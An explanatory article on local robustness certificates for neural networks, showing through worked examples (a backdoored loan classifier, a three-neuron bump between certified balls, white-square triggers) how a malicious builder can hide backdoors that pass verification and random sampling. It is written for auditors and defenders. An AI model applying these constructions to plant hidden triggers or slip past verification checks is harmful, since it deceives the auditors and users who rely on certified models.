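# Neural networks that pass local robustness checks and misbehave elsewhere

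## Local robustness certificates and the untrusted builder

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed list of classes. Training on labelled examples sets the network's weights, often millions of numbers, and nobody can tell how the network will behave just by looking at them. In many trained networks, a change to the input that a person would not notice can change the class. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

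Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that attack programs, which search for adversarial examples, can show that such examples exist but cannot show that there are none. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example lies within a stated distance of a given input. Such a proof is called a local robustness certificate because it covers only the surroundings of one input. A guarantee for the whole input domain, called global robustness, is much harder to get.

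Local robustness certificates are usually applied to a network trained in good faith, where the concern is an outsider tampering with its inputs. They are weaker evidence when the suspect is whoever trained the network, because the trainer had some influence over where it behaves well.

### The bank and its supplier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a firm called Snoogle. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and approves or rejects the loan. The bank can easily check accuracy by running the classifier on applications it held back from training, but these spot-checks miss odd behaviour on inputs that are rare in the data. Snoogle may have built in a mechanism by which a tiny change to any profile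 guarantees approval, and may then sell a "profile-cleaning" service. A paying customer learns which low-order digits of the requested amount to change, and gets the loan by asking for, say, 20,003 dollars instead of 20,000.

Snoogle is the builder, the party that trains and supplies the network and may be malicious. The auditor is the bank, or whoever checks the network on its behalf. A backdoor is behaviour the builder plants in the network that appears only on inputs the builder can produce. The trigger is the change to an input that activates the backdoor.

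Goldwasser and colleagues make this precise for two classes, +1 and −1. The builder's training procedure produces a network h together with a secret key. A second procedure takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h(x′) = −h(x)

for every x in the set of inputs that the backdoor covers. The number γ limits how far the trick may move an input. The builder picks γ and has no reason to disclose it.

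In this definition the change may differ from one input to the next, but many triggers are simpler. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes a model assign any image to the attacker's chosen class. The taxonomy adds that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users would grow suspicious. Lorenz and colleagues mention stickers on traffic signs and special glasses as triggers that have worked in the physical world.

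The builder knows the training data, the training procedure and the key, and can set the weights at will. The auditor has the finished network and some labelled data, but seldom more. Lorenz and colleagues observe that much of a supplier's intellectual property lies in the data and the training procedure, so companies prefer to sell the trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish black-box access to a network, where the auditor can only submit inputs and look at outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor has its full description. The verifiers described below compute on the weights, so they need white-box access. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors provably escape every efficient inspection, even with white-box access. It is also prudent to assume that the builder can guess how the auditor will test the network, including the distance measure, the radius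 and the kind of test data.

### Scores, distances and the ε-ball

Inside the classifier, the last layer computes one score for each class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Write F_j(x) for the score of class j at input x, and f(x) for the predicted class. If f(x) = y, the margin at x is

F_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x),

that is, the score of the winner minus the score of the runner-up.

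Defining "nearby" requires a distance measure. Most of the literature uses one of three, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains using images as the example. The ℓ0 distance counts the coordinates that differ, which for an image means the number of altered pixels. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and it can stay small even when many pixels each change a little. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a limit on it allows every pixel to change by up to the same amount at once.

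The choice matters a good deal. Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Change to the image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brighter by 0.01 | 784 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 3 × 3 square from black to white | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The ε-ball around x is the set of inputs within distance ε of x. In an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.01, each pixel can change by up to about 2.5 grey levels on the usual 0–255 scale. This ball contains the uniformly brightened image but not the image with the white square, even though the square changes only nine pixels.

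### Local robustness as a formula

A classifier f is locally robust at x, with radius ε and distance d, if

for all x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x).

In words: take any input whatever within distance ε of x, and the network puts it in the same class as x. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, and Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, both use this form. A certificate is a proof of the formula for one x, one ε and one d, and the certified region is the ball it covers. (Brau and colleagues use "certificate" for the radius itself, which is worth knowing when reading a supplier's documents.)

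This condition is easier to compute with when stated in terms of scores. Let y be the class at x. Apart from ties, f is robust at x exactly when the score of y stays above every other score throughout the ball. A verifier therefore looks for the minimum, over the ball, of y's score minus the highest other score. If that minimum is positive, the class cannot change within the ball.

As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes, finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. In practice, every known exact method can become impractically slow as the network grows. Where they can, verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum instead. If that bound is positive, the minimum is too, which completes the proof.

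### How a verifier reaches its answer

The main technique is bound propagation. The verifier passes the whole ball through the network, layer by layer, and computes for each neuron a range that is sure to contain every value the neuron can take. At the last layer, it checks whether the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. For example, take a toy network with two inputs and two classes, whose scores are A = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and B = max(0, x₁ − x₂). At x = (0.5, 0.3), the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so the network predicts A. If each input can move by 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, so A is at least 0.6 and B is at most 0.4. This proves that the network predicts A everywhere in the ball.

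If each input can move by 0.18 instead, the same arithmetic gives A at least 0.44 and B at most 0.56, so the proof fails. The network is still robust, since the true smallest lead of A over B is 0.24. The proof fails because the ranges combine the worst case for A with the worst case for B, and no single input produces both (A is lowest when x₁ is small, and B is highest when x₁ is large). The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that approximate methods in general can prove that a property holds, but when they fail to prove it, the property may or may not hold.

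One remedy is to carry linear bounds through the network instead of plain ranges, to keep track of some of the dependence between neurons. Another is branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. In the toy case, halving both input ranges is enough. The bounds then prove that A leads B by at least 0.06 in each of the four resulting boxes, which together cover the ball. The best tools in the latest annual verification contest combine both remedies and run on graphics processors, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

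A typical task in that contest consists of a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, one image, a radius ε and a time limit. There are three possible outcomes:

- Proved: the property holds, and the auditor has a certificate.
- Counterexample: the verifier returns a specific input in the ball with a different class.
- Undecided: the verifier gives up or runs out of time.

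The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The organisers rerun the network on each submitted counterexample. An auditor can do the same, and so needs to trust the verifier very little for a counterexample, but more for a proof. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to submit proofs with their verdicts.

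*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. An unsound verifier can give the auditor false certificates, whereas an incomplete one only misses some true ones. Even a method that is complete in theory returns "undecided" if it runs out of time. Le and Cao, for instance, allowed five minutes per image. An undecided result neither indicates a backdoor nor rules one out.

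Szász and colleagues showed that verifiers can be wrong about the network that actually runs, because floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers and gives results that depend on the order of operations. Everything from here on assumes that the verifiers are right.

### Stability, correctness and certified accuracy

The formula compares f(x′) with f(x) and does not include the true answer. Brau and colleagues state explicitly that a certified prediction is stable but not necessarily correct. If the network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it remains wrong throughout the ball. For example, a loan classifier that approves a hopeless application and every similar one can still have a valid certificate for that prediction.

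Some definitions of local robustness also require the network to be correct. Kaulen and colleagues require f(x′) to equal the true label y₀ for every x′ in the ball around x. The ball includes x itself, so this version fails wherever the network misclassifies x. Where the network classifies x correctly, this version is equivalent to requiring f(x′) = f(x) throughout the ball. An auditor who receives a table of results should find out which version the builder used.

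The robust share is the fraction of test inputs that are certified, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. Certified accuracy is the fraction that are both certified and classified correctly. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports both, under the names "certified ratio" and "certified accuracy". If the network classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly and the verifier certifies 70, the robust share is 70 percent. Certified accuracy could be anywhere from 60 to 70 percent, depending on how many of the ten misclassified inputs are certified.

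A network that approves every loan has a robust share of 100 percent at any radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses certified accuracy to avoid this sort of problem, since that measure penalises wrong predictions as well as missing certificates. It helps only to the extent that the test set is balanced. If nine in ten applicants in the test data deserve a loan, the network that approves everybody still has a certified accuracy of 90 percent.

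Both figures also depend on the verifier. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs at which the network is correct and actually robust, because the verifier leaves some robust inputs undecided.

An auditor also cannot infer from a network's ordinary accuracy how many inputs can be certified. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, and tried to certify each on the same 100 test images. Mean accuracy was 99.468 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007 in the ℓ∞ distance, the certified share averaged 54.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The experiment is small, but the spread is so large that a low certified share can hardly count as a sign of malice, since honest training can produce one by chance.

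### Offline and online certification

Lorenz and colleagues distinguish two times when an auditor can run the verifier. Offline certification happens before deployment and measures the share of held-out test inputs at which the verifier proves robustness. This share is a statistical estimate of robustness in use, and it holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test data. A builder who can add a trigger to inputs after deployment can break that condition at will. The certificates for the test inputs remain true, but they may be irrelevant to the inputs the network then receives.

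Online certification runs the verifier on each input as it arrives. If the proof succeeds, the system returns the predicted class. Otherwise, the system abstains and a fallback takes over, such as a loan officer who reads the application. A successful proof guarantees that if somebody altered the input by no more than ε, the network would have predicted the same class for the original. The proof does not cover larger alterations. Online certification requires computing time for every decision and a fallback that can handle all the inputs for which the verifier fails to find a proof.

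## Reading a set of certificates: what they exclude and what they leave open

Suppose the bank runs its verifier on a few thousand held-out loan applications and gets a certificate for nearly all of them. Every certificate is true, but the network can still contain a backdoor. An example with a single input number shows where the backdoor can be.

### A backdoor between two certificates

Take a network whose input is one number x between 0 and 1, and whose classes are A (reject) and B (approve). With only two classes a single score is enough, namely class B's score minus class A's. The honest network computes

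s(x) = x − 0.5

and predicts B where s(x) is positive and A elsewhere. Assume that this is also the right answer for every applicant.

The auditor checks two inputs, 0.2 and 0.8, with ε = 0.1, and both certificates hold comfortably. The ball around 0.2 runs from 0.1 to 0.3. The score there is at most −0.2, so the network predicts A throughout. The ball around 0.8 runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The score there is at least 0.2, so the network predicts B throughout.

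Now the builder adds a second term to the score:

b(x) = 10 · [ReLU(x − 0.32) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.35) + ReLU(x − 0.38)]

ReLU(z) means max(0, z), the function that most neurons in such networks compute, so the builder needs only three extra neurons. The term works out as follows:

- Up to 0.32, all three ReLUs are zero, and so is b.
- From 0.32 to 0.35, only the first ReLU is active, and b = 10(x − 0.32) rises from 0 to 0.3.
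- From 0.35 to 0.38, the first two are active, and b = 10(0.38 − x) falls back to 0.
- Above 0.38, all three are active and cancel, because (x − 0.32) − 2(x − 0.35) + (x − 0.38) = 0.

The new score, s + b, therefore differs from the old one only between 0.32 and 0.38. It first rises as 11x − 3.7, crossing zero at about 0.336, then falls as 3.3 − 9x, crossing zero again at about 0.367. Between those two crossings, the network approves applicants it should reject.

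| x | s(x) | b(x) | New score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | A |
| 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | A |
| 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.10 | −0.07 | A |
| 0.34 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 | B |
| 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | B |
| 0.38 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | A |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | B |

An applicant at 0.33 who moves to 0.34 gets the loan. That change is a tenth of ε, so a certificate at 0.33 would have ruled out such a small trigger, but nobody computed one there. The certificates at 0.2 and 0.8 still hold because the added term is zero in both balls and leaves the network's outputs there unchanged.

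A given verifier may still be unable to prove them. At 0.2, the three extra neurons are off across the whole ball, so even plain ranges give the proof. At 0.8, all three are on. Plain ranges then lose the cancellation and place b anywhere between −4 and 4, so the proof fails. Linear bounds keep the cancellation, and the proof succeeds. An auditor using plain ranges would get an "undecided" at 0.8, which honest networks also produce.

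A check with a larger radius, ε = 0.15, would have returned a counterexample, because the prediction at 0.2 is stable only to a distance of about 0.136 in the altered network, compared with 0.3 in the unaltered one. But a builder who expected ε = 0.15 could have put the bump between 0.40 and 0.46, outside both balls. A limit on how steeply the score may change would expose the bump in either place, but a local certificate sets no such limit outside its ball. With a one-dimensional input, the auditor could also cover the gap with a few more certificates, but this becomes impractical when the input has hundreds of coordinates.

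### What a true certificate rules out

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor in which the key moves an input x by at most γ, to an x′ in the opposite class. Suppose the auditor has a certificate at x with radius ε, in the same distance measure. If γ ≤ ε, then x′ lies inside the certified ball and has the same class as x, which contradicts the definition. So either the backdoor does not cover x, or it must move x by more than ε.

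This argument does not depend on how the builder planted the backdoor, so it also applies to cryptographic backdoors that no efficient inspection can find. The verifier does not need to find the backdoor, because it proves that no input in the ball changes the class, including any input the builder could compute with a secret key.

If a backdoor covers every input with a trigger of size γ ≤ ε, no input has a certificate of radius ε, and the verifier will return a counterexample or "undecided" for every input. A builder who has to deliver such certificates must therefore exempt some inputs from the backdoor or use a trigger larger than ε.

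The certificates discussed so far concern single predictions. *CBD* (2023) presents a detector for backdoored models and contrasts its guarantee, which concerns the model as a whole, with robustness certificates. A robustness certificate has a single radius, while the detector's guarantee holds for triggers in a two-dimensional region that depends on how much the trigger changes an input and how robustly it works. *CBD* also notes that high certified robustness usually comes from robust training, for which the defender needs full access to the training process. Here only the builder, who is also the suspect, has that access and so largely decides how many certificates there will be.

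For a list T of checked inputs, a full set of certificates proves the following:

for every x in T and every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x).

A builder can get around each part of this statement. The bad behaviour can occur near inputs that are not in T. The trigger can move an input further than ε, or be small only under a different distance measure. Or f(x) can be wrong, and the network can give the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

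### Inputs that nobody checked

The figure that sums up a set of certificates counts only the checked inputs. For example, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls |S|/|𝒳| the robustness of the network, where S is the set of certified inputs and 𝒳 is the dataset. The paper also uses 𝒳 for the set of all inputs that the network accepts. In the formula, 𝒳 can only mean the dataset, but anyone who reads "95 percent robust" in a supplier's brochure can easily mistake a share of the dataset for a share of all possible inputs.

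A near copy of a checked input may lie outside the ball that the input's certificate covers. Suppose ε is 0.04 in the ℓ∞ distance and somebody scans the same handwritten digit again in slightly better light, which makes every pixel 0.05 brighter. A person would hardly see the difference, but the certificate for the first scan does not cover the second.

Who picked the inputs also matters. A builder who supplies the certificates can run the verifier on a thousand inputs and hand over the best hundred. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the inputs in secret, but the builder still knows what ordinary data look like. If nearly all applicants in the example lie close to 0.2 or 0.8, a random sample of them will seldom include anyone near 0.35, while a paying customer can deliberately submit an input there.

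Cullen, Liu and colleagues warn that releasing certificates can reduce security, because attackers can use them too. Their attack uses certificates to search for adversarial examples, and it produced the smallest changes to the input 74 percent more often than comparable attacks.

### Triggers outside the ball

Lorenz and colleagues used a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the upper left corner of the image as the trigger. On a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, it covers 16 of the 784 pixels, or 2 percent. That corner is normally black, so each of the 16 pixels goes from 0 to 1. This changes the image by 16 in ℓ0 distance, √16 = 4 in ℓ2, and 1 in ℓ∞. The largest radius they certified was ε = 0.05 in ℓ∞, so the change is 20 times that radius. On a colour image, which has three values per pixel, the same square can change the image by up to √48, about 6.9, in ℓ2.

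The auditor cannot fix this by raising ε. The image in which every pixel has brightness 0.5 lies within ℓ∞ distance 0.5 of every possible image, so at ε = 0.5 every ball contains it, and all certified inputs must share its class. A digit classifier can therefore have certificates for more than one class only when ε is below 0.5. To cover a white square on a black background, ε would have to be 1. At that radius, each ball contains every possible image, so a single certificate would mean that the network assigns every image the same class.

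Switching to ℓ2 does not help much, because an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 4 to cover the square. Changing each of the 784 pixels by ε produces a change of 28ε in ℓ2, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 guarantees robustness in ℓ∞ only up to 1/28, or about 0.036. An ℓ∞ certificate does cover the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, because no single pixel can change by more than the ℓ2 distance. An ℓ0 certificate for 16 pixels would cover the square wherever the builder put it, but would not cover a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

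Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, write that only some backdoors work like universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that mislead an unmodified network on any input. A model that is certifiably robust to adversarial examples is also robust to these backdoors. But they hold that certification is ineffective against physical and semantic triggers. A physical trigger is a feature of the scene in front of the camera, such as a certain object. A semantic trigger is a feature of an unaltered input, such as a car's rare colour or a particular name in a review. They add that certified defences also fail against an attacker who uses a different distance measure from the defender.

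Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov support this by argument rather than by an experiment on certified networks, but the arithmetic for the white square supports their claim. They also object to large radii because some small changes should change the answer, such as adding a horizontal line across the top of a handwritten 1. A certificate that covered this change would prove that the network gets the altered digit wrong.

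### Stable errors

When the trigger is semantic, such as a car's odd colour, there may be no clean original to measure a distance from, because the photograph of the car is itself the input. The certificate is still valid if the network makes a stable error, giving the same wrong answer for the photograph and for everything within ε of it.

The one-dimensional network can be certified at an input it misclassifies. It predicts B everywhere from 0.34 to 0.36, so a certificate at 0.35 with ε = 0.01 is true, although the right answer is A. The proof fails at the auditor's radius of 0.1 because the flipped zone is only 0.03 wide. A builder who wants the error to pass at 0.1 needs a wider zone, and can get it without any bump. The score s(x) = x − 0.32 satisfies both original certificates but wrongly approves everyone between 0.32 and 0.5. It can also be certified at 0.45 with radius 0.1, because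 the prediction is B from 0.35 to 0.55.

The verifier analyzes only f, so making it more accurate or faster will not reveal such an error. The auditor needs another source for the correct answer. For test inputs, the correct labels are enough, and certified accuracy uses them. They don't help with a semantic trigger that is absent from the test data, and a builder who chooses the trigger can pick a rare one.

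### A measured case: digits and traffic signs

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023; first released in 2021) measures how a hidden trigger affects certificates. The attacker wants to make the verifier fail often enough to overwhelm the human or machine serving as a fallback. An auditor can also use the results to see how a backdoored network looks in an ordinary offline check.

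The MNIST experiments used small networks with four fully connected layers, a separate one trained for each radius. The verifier was run on the entire test set twice, first on the clean images and then with the white square added to each. In one variant, the attacker builds the network and controls all of its training. In the other, the attacker only adds images with the square to someone else's training data, equal in number to 1 percent of the clean images.

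The table gives the percentage of test images that the verifier certified, for honest networks trained for provable robustness and for networks from a malicious builder:

| ε | Clean images, honest | Clean images, backdoored | With square, honest | With square, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 61.5 |
| 0.02 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 14.6 |
| 0.03 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 17.0 |
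| 0.04 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 20.5 |

At ε = 0.04, the certified share on clean images is 95.7 percent for the networks without the backdoor and 95.6 percent for those with it. Mean accuracy on clean images is also nearly the same, at 98.8 and 98.6 percent. Adding the square leaves the certified share at 95.7 percent for the networks without the backdoor but lowers it to 10.5 percent for those with it. The networks without the backdoor are the control, and the square alone does not lower their share, so the drop must come from the backdoor.

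The drops recomputed from these figures range from 36.7 to 85.2 percentage points. Two of the differences printed in the 2021 version do not match its entries. It lists the drop at ε = 0.01 as 35 points. It also lists the drop in mean accuracy on images with the square as 48 points, but a fall from 98.8 to 46.9 percent is 51.9 points.

This backdoor is designed to reduce certifiability, not to produce a chosen label. In a further variant, the network still classified 98.6 percent of the images with the square correctly, but the certified share of those images fell to 7.8 percent at ε = 0.03 and to zero at ε = 0.05. Snoogle would want a trigger that gets loans approved, which Lorenz and colleagues did not build. A chosen label would plausibly be as easy to hide, because the square lies outside every certified ball regardless of how the network responds to it.

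The traffic-sign experiment used a German collection with 43 classes, a convolutional network, and only the variant with tampered training data. With training for provable robustness, the certified share on clean images at ε = 0.005 was 83.2 percent without the backdoor and 82.2 percent with it. On images with the square, the backdoor lowered the share from 83.0 to 40.8 percent. With ordinary training, the backdoor also lowered the share on clean images, from 46.7 to 38.4 percent.

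The effect also appeared with a second verifier, DeepPoly, which certified almost the same shares of images as the first on the tampered digit networks at ε = 0.02. The effect was weaker in a larger traffic sign network with six convolutional layers, where the verifier certified only 20 percent of clean images and 10 percent of images with the square at ε = 0.005. All the networks are small by current standards, and there seems to be no independent replication.

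One set of digit networks, trained for provable robustness on the tampered data, also produced many stable errors. On images with the square, their certified share fell to 33.8 percent at ε = 0.02, then rose to 93.6 percent at ε = 0.05, almost as high as on clean images. Their mean accuracy on the same images was 8.8 percent, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

That accuracy is an average over the networks for all five radii, so the network for ε = 0.05 may have scored above 8.8 percent, but it scored at most 44 percent, even if the other four got every image wrong. At least 49 percent of the images with the square therefore had a valid certificate for the wrong digit. Lorenz and colleagues conjecture that training for provable robustness rewards wide margins so heavily that the network assigns arbitrary but robust labels. An auditor who tested this network on images with the square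 but checked only the certified share would have found almost nothing wrong.

### How much the score depends on the random seed

In the traffic sign networks with ordinary training, the backdoor lowered the certified share on clean images by about 8 points. To notice the drop, an auditor would have to know what a network without the backdoor would have scored, and the seed experiment by Le and Cao suggests that there is often no such number.

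The certified shares of Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks differed by as much as 83 points, and they also varied widely at radii other than 0.007. The mean share was 81.6 percent at ε = 0.006, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points, and 22.3 percent at ε = 0.008, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with ten networks that decide whether a picture of Mars's surface contains frost. The standard deviation of the certified share was smaller for these networks, between 4.9 and 11.8 points depending on the radius, but still many times the standard deviation of their accuracy, which was 0.198 points.

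A shortfall of 8 points would be hard to distinguish from variation of this size. The results of Lorenz and colleagues may include some of this variation too. They report two different certified shares on images with the square, 15.6 percent in one place and 3.5 percent in another, for tampered MNIST networks with ordinary training, at ε = 0.02 and with 1 percent of added images.

Published results do not supply a yardstick either. Le and Cao looked at eleven papers that claim improvements in certified robustness and found that none reported a confidence interval. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, which is less than the largest standard deviation in either of their own experiments. (For the Mars networks, the difference from 9.85 points was not statistically significant.)

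Each certificate is still a valid proof about the weights the auditor has, whatever seed produced them. Variation between seeds matters when someone uses the score to judge the builder's conduct. A high score is poor evidence of good faith, because a builder can train fifty networks and deliver the one that scores best. Le and Cao object to this practice even among honest researchers. It treats the seed as a setting to tune after seeing the verification results, and a large gain from a new seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of its task.

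Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that produces many certificates on one set of images does so on another. They split the 100 test images into two halves, counted each network's certificates in both, and computed the correlation across the ten networks. On MNIST it was between 0.966 and 0.989, so a network that did well on one half did well on the other. On the Mars images it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, and Le and Cao conclude that the best seed on one test set may not be the best on the next. The Mars figures are rough, though, because with only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

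Le and Cao used ordinary training throughout. Networks trained for provable robustness may vary less, since the honest and backdoored networks in the MNIST table above differ by at most 0.4 points on clean images. Less variation would give the auditor a steadier baseline, but the backdoor hardly changed those networks' scores on clean images.

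## Measuring how much of the input space was checked

Each certificate covers a ball of inputs, and a backdoor can sit anywhere outside the certified balls. An auditor can measure how much lies outside by volume, by counting how many fresh inputs land in the certified balls, or by drawing inputs at random and bounding how often the network fails on them. The same audit can look very poor on one of these measures and excellent on another.

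### Volume

The possible MNIST images form a cube of volume 1 with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a smaller cube with side 0.2. Suppose the auditor obtains a certificate at this radius for all 10,000 images in the MNIST test set. Together, the balls fill at most

10⁴ · 0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁴

of the space. The true figure is lower still, because a black pixel can only get brighter, which cuts the width of the ball in that direction from 0.2 to 0.1. At radius 0.3, the same calculation gives 10⁴ · 0.6⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁰.

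Five balls of radius 0.1 cover the whole input range of the one-dimensional network with the hidden bump. Covering the MNIST cube takes 5⁷⁸⁴ balls of the same radius, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is too many for any conceivable verifier to check. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, also conclude that a finite set of neighbourhoods cannot practically cover such a high-dimensional input space.

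Enumeration is more practical for small inputs. A loan classifier with five numerical inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, needs only 5⁵ = 3,125 balls, which a verifier can work through. Ten inputs need nearly 10 million balls, and twenty need about 10¹⁴. Even with five inputs, the verifier cannot certify balls that straddle the boundary between approval and rejection, so some of the space stays uncovered, but the auditor would know where those gaps are.

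For images, measuring coverage by volume makes it look worse than it is. A point picked at random from the MNIST cube has a random brightness at every pixel and looks like static. Handwritten digits take up a minute part of the cube, so 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ of the total volume could in principle be a decent share of the meaningful inputs. The auditor cannot calculate that share without a formal description of those inputs, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note generally does not exist. The auditor also cannot ignore the noise, because a person who wants to activate a backdoor can submit a very strange image unless somebody looks at the images before the network classifies them.

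### Fresh inputs in old balls

A more practical measure is how many of the inputs expected in use fall inside balls that are already certified. The auditor could certify balls around half of the test images and count how many of the other half land inside them. This count differs from the certified share in the previous sections, for which the verifier computes a separate certificate at every test input.

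At the usual radii, such as 0.1 and even 0.3, an ℓ∞ ball around one MNIST test image contains no other test image. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from every MNIST test image to the nearest other one. The closest two images are 0.33 apart, and most are much further from their nearest neighbour. The distances are large because ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference at any single pixel. Two handwritten sevens are close to 1 apart if one has ink at a pixel where the other is blank.

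A supplier can truthfully report certificates for 95 percent of the test images even if the certified balls around them contain almost none of the images the network will receive next week. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that verified regions around reference inputs are too small to include the inputs of a test set, and they propose defining regions by patterns of active neurons instead.

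This measure shows whether certificates computed before deployment apply directly to the inputs that come later. They may when the data is a table with few columns and many nearly identical rows. If the certificates cover none of the later inputs, the auditor can still use the certified inputs as a sample to estimate how the network behaves on similar ones.

### Random inputs and the 3/n bound

Let p be the probability that the network fails on an input drawn at random from some distribution. The auditor draws n inputs independently. The chance that all of them pass is

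(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

If p were 3/n or more, the chance of seeing no failures in n draws would be at most e⁻³, which is just under 0.05. An auditor who sees no failures in n draws can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/n. This means that if p is actually 3/n or more, the auditor would make this false statement in fewer than one audit in twenty. Three hundred draws without a failure give a bound of 1 percent, and 10,000 give 0.03 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

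The auditor decides what counts as a failure, which can be a wrong answer or the lack of a certificate at radius ε. Brau and colleagues treat certified accuracy as an estimate of a probability, so it has a margin of error like any other figure from a sample.

Usually, some draws do fail. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, use an exact test for this case. To support the claim that the failure rate is at most κ after k failures in n draws, the auditor computes how likely k or fewer failures would be if the rate were exactly κ:

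Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) · κⁱ · (1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. The data support the claim if the result is at most 0.05. With k = 0 the sum is (1 − κ)ⁿ, which is the case above. In Mu and Lim's example, the network fails on 2 of 30 draws and somebody claims a failure rate of at most 1 percent. The sum is 0.9967, so the data give no support to the claim at all.

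An advantage of these bounds is that they do not depend on the number of input dimensions, so 10,000 random images are as informative about a failure rate as 10,000 random loan applications. Computing the bounds also requires no access to the network's weights if a failure means a wrong answer.

### Why sampling does not reach a backdoor

In the one-dimensional network, the wrong approvals occupy a strip 0.0303 wide. A hundred uniform draws would hit it with a probability of about 95 percent. Now suppose the builder ties the bad behaviour to ten coordinates, each of which must lie in a strip of that width. The probability that a uniform draw satisfies all ten conditions is

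0.0303¹⁰ ≈ 6.5 · 10⁻¹⁶.

At a million draws per second, finding the first failure would take about 49 years on average, while the paying customer, who knows the ten strips, can trigger one on the first attempt. After 10,000 draws without a failure, the auditor can correctly state that the failure rate is below 3 · 10⁻⁴, but the true rate is about 460 billion times smaller than that bound.

Sampling from realistic data instead of the whole cube does not solve this, because the builder can choose a trigger that never occurs naturally. If no ordinary MNIST image has a white square in the corner, like the one Lorenz and colleagues used, that trigger has probability zero under the auditor's distribution, and drawing more images will not find it. The 3/n bound still holds, but it covers only ordinary images, not the triggered images an attacker would submit.

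Sampling is a poor way to find the worst case, even when nobody has hidden anything in the network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen studied ordinary image classifiers, looking for the largest margin an image can have and still change class under a given alteration, such as a small black square in the middle. Given three hours per problem, their solver, VHAGaR, established lower bounds on that margin that were 9.2 times those from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times those from sampling the whole cube.

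### Verifying many balls at once

One response to low coverage is to verify more balls in the same time. Most verifiers treat each ball as a new problem, although the balls around similar inputs lead to similar calculations. BaVerLy, the verifier that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built, handles them in small groups:

1. It runs each input through the network, records which neurons are active, and groups inputs whose patterns of active neurons are alike.
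2. It computes ranges for each ball separately, up to some intermediate layer.
3. From that layer on, it treats the group as one problem and asks a solver whether any point in any of the balls' ranges leads to a different class.
4. If there is no such point, it has proved every ball in the group. If there is one, the solver also reports which ball's range contains it. BaVerLy then checks that ball on its own from the first layer, and continues with the rest of the group.

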